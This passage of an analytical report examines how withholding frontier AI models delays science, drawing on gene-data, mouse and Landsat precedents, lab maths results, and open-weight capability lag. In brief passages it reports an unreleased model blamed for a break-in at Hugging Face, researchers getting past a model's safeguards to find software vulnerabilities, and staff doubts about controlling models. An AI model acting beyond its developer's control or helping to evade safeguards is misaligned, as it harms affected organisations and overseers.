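Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30 percent. The estimates for papers range more widely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

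Her third test is the most useful for thinking about delays. The public project freed 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Judging by earlier publications, neither group was more promising, so the main difference was that the second group stayed restricted for a year longer. Research on each group picked up in the year it became free, and scientists were soon publishing about as much on one group as on the other. But they had not made up the missing year by 2008, when they still knew of fewer links between traits and the genes freed in 2003.

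The evidence is consistent with the later group staying one year behind throughout. This makes sense if scientists work at their normal pace once a restriction ends, because catching up would require them to work faster. If so, the loss did not grow, and one year of delay set back progress on those genes by about one year. However, the test has limited statistical power. The gap in known links was significant in only four of the years after 2001, and in two of those only at the looser 10 percent level.

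The restriction had a surprisingly large effect, given that academics were exempt from most of it. Williams suggests that they were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Many biologists also hoped to commercialise their work, which made the exemption less useful to them. Vetted access to AI models could deter researchers in the same way, since they have to accept terms, arrange approval and guess which uses are allowed.

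The study has two important caveats. First, Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if scientists had studied them as much as the others, but science as a whole lost less than that if scientists studied other genes instead. The loss would then be the difference in value between the projects they would have chosen and the ones they did. Second, Celera's entry seems to have sped up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Williams measured the harm from the restriction once Celera existed, but Celera might not have existed without the prospect of selling access.

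Abandoned work is also hard to see in counts of papers, because papers appear long after the work behind them begins. *Pandemic's effect on scientists may be long lasting, study finds* (2021) reports a loose parallel. By late 2021, researchers' output had mostly returned to its pre-pandemic level, but scientists who did not work on COVID-19 had started 36 percent fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. A count of papers alone would have missed that decline. However, closing laboratories disrupts research much more than lacking an AI model does, and many of the missing projects may have started later.

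### Who asks the first questions

Restrictions can also change which questions scientists ask. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont held rights to two kinds of engineered mice. One kind, the OncoMouse, readily develops cancer. The other is made with a technique called Cre-lox, which lets scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues. Late in the decade, DuPont's agreements with the NIH made both cheaper for academics to use.

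*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied lines of research. It did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, though it might have if the rights had been an important incentive. An early draft of the study, cited by Williams, found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to those on the other mice.

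The researchers measured variety by counting keywords that had never before appeared in research citing a given mouse. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, new keywords normally become rarer as a paper ages, because later work covers similar ground. For the Cre-lox and OncoMouse papers, new keywords became more common again once access improved. A new keyword is a rough sign of a new research direction, but it doesn't show that the direction was a good one.

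A larger example is Landsat, a NASA satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and did not allow scientists to share images. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share freely. A typical study needed six images, so even without sharing, the cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000.

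Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, analysed about 24,000 publications that used Landsat satellite images. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Easier access should help research more on the blocks with many good images, because researchers would have more images to use.

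After 1995, publications on the well-photographed blocks tripled relative to the others, and highly cited publications rose sixfold. The starting numbers were a small fraction of one paper per block per year, which makes large multiples easier to reach. Landsat papers also increased disproportionately compared with other papers in earth and environmental science, so a general boom in the field doesn't explain the increase.

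Scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries gained most. Researchers who had not used Landsat before 1995 introduced 3,982 new study locations, while papers with at least one experienced user introduced 1,965. The newcomers published more papers, but after adjusting for that, their papers were still 15 percent more likely to cover a new place. They also studied new subjects. One Chinese study used the images to track a freshwater snail that spreads an infectious disease in Sichuan, a topic that Western scientists might well have ignored.

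Unlike the figures for well-photographed blocks, the findings about new places and subjects only describe what happened after 1995 and don't prove that easier access caused it. Science in China and elsewhere was growing quickly in those years anyway. Landsat is also a single case, in which many scientists couldn't afford the images for ten years and there were no rival satellite images until the early 1990s. Still, it seems that counting papers from established laboratories would miss part of the loss with AI too, because the people with unusual questions are often those without access.

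### How much does AI add to research?

How much research is lost by waiting for a model depends on what the model would have added. Researchers have tried to measure what AI adds to scientists' output in general, but this is easy to get wrong. A common method dates a scientist's adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flags one of their abstracts as written with AI help. Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show that this method makes output seem to rise after adoption even if AI has no effect.

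The reason is that a scientist who posts more papers in a month has more chances to be flagged. Suppose that a scientist is equally likely to post zero, one or two papers in any month, and that the detector flags each paper with a probability of 20 percent. The true average is one paper a month throughout. But the months before the first flag are by definition months without one, so they tend to be quiet months, with an average of 0.85 papers. The month of the first flag is a busy one, with an average of 1.64. After that the average returns to one, so output appears to have risen by 17 percent, although nothing has changed. (These numbers are an illustration; Bergeaud and Bosquet ran a full simulation and also re-examined data from an earlier study.)

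*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) avoids this problem because it does not identify who used AI. It compares submissions in mathematics with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other fields chosen to match mathematics closely up to December 2025. Between January and August 2026, mathematicians submitted 47,127 papers, 11.9 percent more than the 42,113 the mixture predicted. From 2022 to 2025, the yearly gap was always under 2 percent in either direction.

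ChatGPT had been public for three years by then, so the timing fits the idea that models became much more useful to mathematicians after passing some threshold of ability. If so, waiting for a model that passes such a threshold would lose far more research than waiting for a slightly better version of the last one. But other things could have raised submissions in 2026, including changes in who submits papers and how they divide their work among them, and more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. The placebo test gave a probability of 1 in 15, the lowest value that a comparison of 15 cases can give, so its evidence is suggestive but not strong.

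A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence of cause, though on a much narrower question. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent AI-generated feedback on more than 31,000 preprints to their authors, in 133 countries and regions. Authors who received feedback were 12.55 percent more likely, in relative terms, to revise their papers than authors who received none. The experiment compared AI feedback with no AI feedback, whereas the delays of 2026 left most scientists with the previous model. Their loss is the difference between the two models, which nobody has measured for scientific work.

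### When the delay lasts weeks

Most of these restrictions lasted one to ten years, while the public waited 63 days for a counterpart to Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a withheld model would let a research group do 20 percent more work each day than the best model it can already use. After 63 days without it, the group is behind by 12.6 days of its usual work. If the Celera result carries over, the group never makes up those days, but it doesn't fall further behind. That is a minor setback for one group, but across 1,000 such groups it adds up to about 35 years of one group's work.

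The 20 percent figure is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. If scientists resemble Hua's developers, the true figure is close to zero for everyday tasks such as writing code for an analysis. If a project is impossible without the withheld model, the group loses all 63 days on that project, though it can probably work on something else meanwhile.

Scientists have less reason to abandon a project over a short delay, at least if they know when the delay will end. Celera's users knew that the genes would be free by 2003. In 2026, few scientists outside the vetted programmes could know when they would get a withheld model, and a doctoral student with a year of funding left can't plan around an unknown date. Announcing a date could therefore reduce the loss without shortening the delay.

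The Landsat and mouse findings apply least well to delays of weeks. Newcomers took years to learn to use the images, choose new places to study and publish the results, so a two-month delay would hardly have changed which subjects the field took up. Repeated delays might matter more. If every new model reaches outsiders 63 days late, they are never more than 63 days behind, but vetted users get the first chance at the research each release makes possible.

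The block on biology is different because it did not end after 63 days for biologists without approval. They could not easily evade it, and some had no equally good substitute. They were in a similar position to scientists who wanted to work on Celera's genes, but with no exemption for academic research and no end date for the restriction.

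## Who makes discoveries while a model is unreleased?

The developer's own staff make most of the discoveries while a model is unreleased, and outside companies given early access sometimes make them too. Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and one start-up used unreleased models to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They published the results, so anyone can build on them. But other mathematicians could not use the models on their own problems, and many younger ones began to doubt they had a future in the field.

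### Results from models that outsiders could not use

Developers use every frontier model before the public can. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies spend weeks or months testing and improving a model before they release it. Unsolved problems are a good test of a strong model, so this testing can produce discoveries.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presents results from an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the API price of OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the second week of September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so other mathematicians got the model about five weeks after the paper came out.

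The next wait for a release was longer. OpenAI began training another model on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model, on 372 problems. The model was still unreleased on 24 November, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). By then, OpenAI's staff had been using it for at least 64 days.

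| Published in 2026 | Result | Who ran the model | When the public got the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Ten problems in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI | Early September |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Not by 24 November |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | OpenAI | Not by 24 November |
| Early November | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, with an Anthropic model | Not by early November |
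| November | Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician at Anthropic | Not by 24 November |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | Anthropic | Not by 2 December |

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent of the 372, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

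Physical Superintelligence is the only outside company in the table. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the start-up's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had worked through the proof and understood it. A small company could therefore prove a major theorem before the rest of the field without building a frontier model, provided that a developer gave it early access.

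When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, meaning a smaller space that the rotation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. A Hilbert space of this kind is an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, and a bounded operator never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor.

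Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by Claude, constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

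### What a published proof gives to everyone else

Anyone with enough training can check a proof without the tool that produced it, and a physicist who needs a theorem can use it the day it appears, whoever found it. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI models make the discoveries. He sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. On this view, OpenAI's closed model did less harm than Celera's restrictions on gene data, because Celera restricted the results themselves.

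Publication also exposes mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error broke the argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

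Many mathematicians still objected. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of their research. OpenAI had also approached several leading researchers about an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

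AGMAI issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after collecting more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Constantin quotes its warning that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". In Capucci's (2026) summary, companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

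OpenAI declined to stop, arguing in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has to test its internal models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields. It says it wants to give scientists the model behind the October results and is working on a responsible release.

In the August case, if OpenAI had kept Astra away from open problems until its release, the ten problems would probably have stayed open for about five more weeks. After that, any subscriber could have tried them. Getting the answers five weeks sooner is a small gain for problems that had been open for years, and other mathematicians lost the chance to solve them first. The argument for early testing is stronger when a model stays unreleased for a long time, because the world would otherwise wait longer for the answers.

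In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes a complicated mix of feelings about OpenAI's results, though his first reaction was "Wow". He had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the topics in the August batch and had done some of his proudest work there.

### Choosing the questions and checking the method

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so the public benefited from its closed model only on those problems. A mathematician with a different question had to wait for the model's release or use a weaker one.

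Many university departments could have afforded to use the model on a problem they cared about, but OpenAI was not selling access. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its top subscription plan at the time of GPT-6. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. The model made progress on about one in 11 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost $1,100 to $11,000, including the failed attempts.

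Outsiders also can't measure how good the model is. AGMAI had asked companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the estimated cost for each result. It had also asked them to explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI published the number of attempts and an average figure for computing, but Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls. OpenAI says it is looking at community-run alternatives.

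The missing details make it harder for researchers to plan their work. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent, about five times the October figure. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, or OpenAI may have used more computing power on each problem the first time. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic would want to know which rate applies to that topic, but no one outside the company can run the model to find out. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubt they can build on the findings without access to the model.

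Anyone who reads the proofs can reproduce them, so this problem affects research on AI and research planning more than mathematics. Closed models raise harder questions in experimental science, where readers can't confirm a finding by following an argument.

### The enzyme dispute

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the agents had noticed an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

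Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the Anthropic agents' result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied the team's work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than the company suggested.

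*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on the transcripts of users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen work did not reach Anthropic's biologists by either of the two most obvious routes. The statements don't address Mestre's point about human guidance. Two groups searching for similar enzymes can also find the same one independently, as often happens in science. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to see the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents and the record of what the agents did.

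Even if Anthropic did nothing wrong, the dispute shows that it has a conflict of interest, because biologists send it their unpublished ideas and it now does biology itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new laboratory is for physical experiments, so the company can both search for findings and test them.

Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, propose two rules that would apply here. Unpublished research should be protected by default, and nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research. Without rules they trust, some scientists will probably keep their best ideas away from the models and lose the models' help.

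### Credit and careers

Academic mathematicians get jobs largely by proving theorems first. When an AI company is first to prove a theorem that a young mathematician has been working on, the mathematician can lose years of work towards a job, even though mathematics has gained a theorem.

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their prospects and received 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, so they were not reacting to the 722 manuscripts. They had already seen the August results, and some may have answered after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

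The survey measures expectations, and some of the pessimists will stay in the field. People who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. More importantly for access, the survey can't separate the effect of powerful AI from the effect of keeping it closed. If OpenAI had released its model immediately, someone else might have used it to solve a student's thesis problem the same week. The student would still have lost the problem, but could have used the model on the next one.

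A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard on 22 and 23 October looked for ways to protect such careers. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop primarily valuing the first proof of a result, especially where AI tools can easily find the argument. It also recommends that departments give credit for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI model's results, and for making computer-checked proofs readable to people. It suggests that departments might accept job applications without research plans during the transition.

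These changes would reduce the harm from losing a race to a closed model, but they would not help a mathematician who needs the model to answer a question. For that reason, the summit also called for partnerships between universities, companies and government.

Credit has also been a problem in the published papers. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had broken academic norms. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. AGMAI later asked companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if the model had found them independently.

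### Models that may never come out

All these effects would last longer if developers stopped releasing their best models. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problems of controlling these models, while others want training to stop.

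Under one proposal, the most capable models would stay inside the companies that develop them, and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. These products might help scientists a good deal, but the companies would decide which fields got one and what it could do, so a scientist with an unusual question could wait indefinitely for a suitable one.

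An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Recent incidents support Anthropic's point. Mills attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face to an unreleased model, so withholding the model from the public did not protect that company. Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it, but its developer still has to control it. If the developer can't, scientists lose access and the public is still exposed to the model's own behaviour.

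## How soon do available models match a withheld one?

Twice in 2026, a competitor's public model matched many of a withheld model's abilities within about two weeks. Open-weight models took longer, with most estimates between three and eight months. Neither kind of model has reliably helped biologists, because Anthropic has restricted its newer public models as they have become good at biology, and nobody has measured how well open-weight models do professional biology.

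### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between when a model first reaches a level of performance and when a substitute becomes available to a given user. If the first model reached a score S on date T, and a model scoring at least S became available to the user on date D, the lag is D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to open-weight models, using the capability index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and it scored 51. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a closed model from 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

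The formula gives a lag only once a substitute exists. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, and no open-weight model had come near that by mid-June, so its lag was still growing. The formula also measures the lag on the day the open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. If nobody releases a better open-weight model in the next two months, users of open weights will by then be 5.4 months behind.

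The research group Epoch AI avoids this second problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the best closed model was last not clearly better. The average lag was four months.

Epoch tested whether one model was "clearly better" than another by recalculating their scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of those recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

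Uncertainty in Epoch's scores can make it hard to tell how far behind a model is. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025), so by score alone it was at least five months behind. However, Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of most of the closed models released since.

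### How far behind are open-weight models?

Government testers have mostly found longer lags than Epoch's four months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

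The UK AI Security Institute tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one on hacking and one on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Ability | Model or period | Lag in months |
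|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
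| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests alone can nearly double the estimated lag, as the two overall results for GLM-5.2 show. The GLM and DeepSeek models in the table are Chinese, as were the best open-weight models in Epoch's data for early 2026, so these results also roughly indicate how far China trails the United States. None of the estimates is for biology.

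### Why the lag in real work can be longer

CAISI's scores show why a single number can mislead. The table compares the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April, with those of a rival's public model and an open-weight model. CAISI tested the two American models with some safeguards switched off.

| Test | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April | GLM-5.2, 16 June |
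|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.9% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 83.0% | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 80.1% | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 57.2% | 40.7% | 21.4% |

On the first test, GLM-5.2 caught up with Mythos Preview in 70 days. But all three models answer more than 90% of its multiple-choice questions correctly, so the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. On the programming task, GLM-5.2 did only about half as much as Mythos Preview.

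PortBench is also the only one of the four tests that CAISI keeps private. Scores on a public test can overstate a model's ability, because developers can tune the model to the test or the questions can end up in its training data. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public tests.

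When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index on 27 October, it based 60 percent of the score on tests with private questions or answers. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12. Several of the tests were new, so privacy may not explain the whole change. The weights of the best open-weight model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, were not yet available, so the gap was at least 12 points for anyone who needed to download a model.

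The lag is also greater on long tasks. On AISI's short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The longer lag could still matter to scientists, because much scientific work with AI agents involves long chains of steps, in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

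The estimates also leave out most withheld models, because Epoch includes only models with enough public results. Epoch warns that leading companies do not always release their best models. If an open-weight model matches each publicly released model after four months, and vetted users had each of those models 63 days before the public, then users of open weights are about six months behind vetted users. Mythos Preview was first used internally 105 days before the public release of Fable 5, and a lead of that length would put users of open weights more than seven months behind the developer's own staff.

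Benchmarks can also overstate the gap between available and withheld models, because many jobs don't need the best model. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet Epoch's researchers used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Available models also seem to have been good enough for most of the developers Hua studied when Fable 5 disappeared in June.

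### Rivals and cheaper models

GPT-5.5 became publicly available 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's results, the differences between the two models on the science questions, the olympiad problems and the programming task are small enough to be due to chance. A chemist or physicist whose work resembles those tests therefore waited about two weeks for a substitute, compared with 63 days for Fable 5. Security researchers who needed working exploits had no equal substitute, because GPT-5.5 scored far lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

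A government can also withhold a model when substitutes are already on sale. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the June export controls came after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Anthropic had reason to stress this because it wanted its model back on the market, but if it was right, the lag for that task was zero.

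Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows how the same delay can affect some users more than others. Google announced the model on 28 October and gave it first to selected cyber defenders. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that the model scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone could use. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts it at 65. By overall score, the public had a better model than Carbon 12 days after Google's announcement.

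Google released Carbon itself to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, a day after Fable 5.2 arrived (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription to Google's AI Ultra plan, which costs at least $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Fable 5.2 therefore shortened the wait by one day, at a token price four times Carbon's introductory rate.

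The overall score hides larger differences between tasks. These are the scores in Anthropic's comparison for two kinds of work:

| Model | Public since | Scientific research tasks | Business workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 64.8% | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 74.6% | 51.4% |

Scientists with GPT-6 Astra had a model at least as good as Carbon before Google announced Carbon, though Astra's lead on the science test is only two or three tasks out of about 70. None of the other models here matched Carbon at automating office work, so people who needed it for that waited the full 13 days for its release.

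Developers also match or overtake their own best models with cheaper ones. In Epoch's data, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, scored 156.3 in May, almost the same as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro three months earlier. In November, eight days after Carbon's general release, Gemini 4 Neon slightly outscored it and cost about 17 percent less per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

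### Kimi K3: open weights that few can run

On 16 July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and made it available online. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.

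A week after the launch, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 gained full control of its target in none of the 41 exercises, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. So 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general use but well behind it on the hardest hacking tasks.

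Moonshot scheduled the weights for 27 July, eleven days after the announcement. Most scientists could already use the hosted model, so the date mattered mainly to those who needed to modify the model or keep their data on their own machines. Few of them could afford to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed at least eight specialised chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Halving the precision would reduce that to ten, still far more than most laboratories and hospitals could afford.

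Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere might therefore wait a year for a model it can run itself, while users without that constraint can use the hosted version on the first day.

Distillation may be one reason open-weight models have followed so closely. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. If it is true, distilling GPT-5.5 took less than two months, because GLM-5.2 came out 54 days after it.

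Withholding a model slows distillation, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Blocking a subject probably has a similar effect within that subject. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if the public American models had refused most requests for exploits, leaving few examples to learn from. A model distilled from Fable 5 would likewise gain very little of its knowledge of virology.

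Developers of open-weight models have begun to stage their releases too. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the company's guardrails as temporary, unlike the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai conceded it could not control how people used the weights once they were public. The weights were public by 27 October.

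### Restrictions that follow the capability

In early September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's best model for designing proteins that attach to a target, and only vetted organisations could use it. By late October, the public could use Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that scored 82.6 percent on Anthropic's test of this skill, compared with 79.1 percent for Mythos 5.1. Judged by this score alone, publicly available models caught up with the withheld one in less than two months.

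But Anthropic got the 82.6 percent with the safeguards off, and it sells Opus 5.5 to the public with them on. A drug designer without approval can buy a model at least as good as Mythos 5.1 at this work and still not get that help. Anthropic bases its restrictions on what a model can do, whatever its name or price. It gave Opus 5.5 safeguards like Fable's once the Opus line became strong enough at biology to need them. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 made a similar gain in hacking and beat Mythos 5.1 on both of the company's tests.

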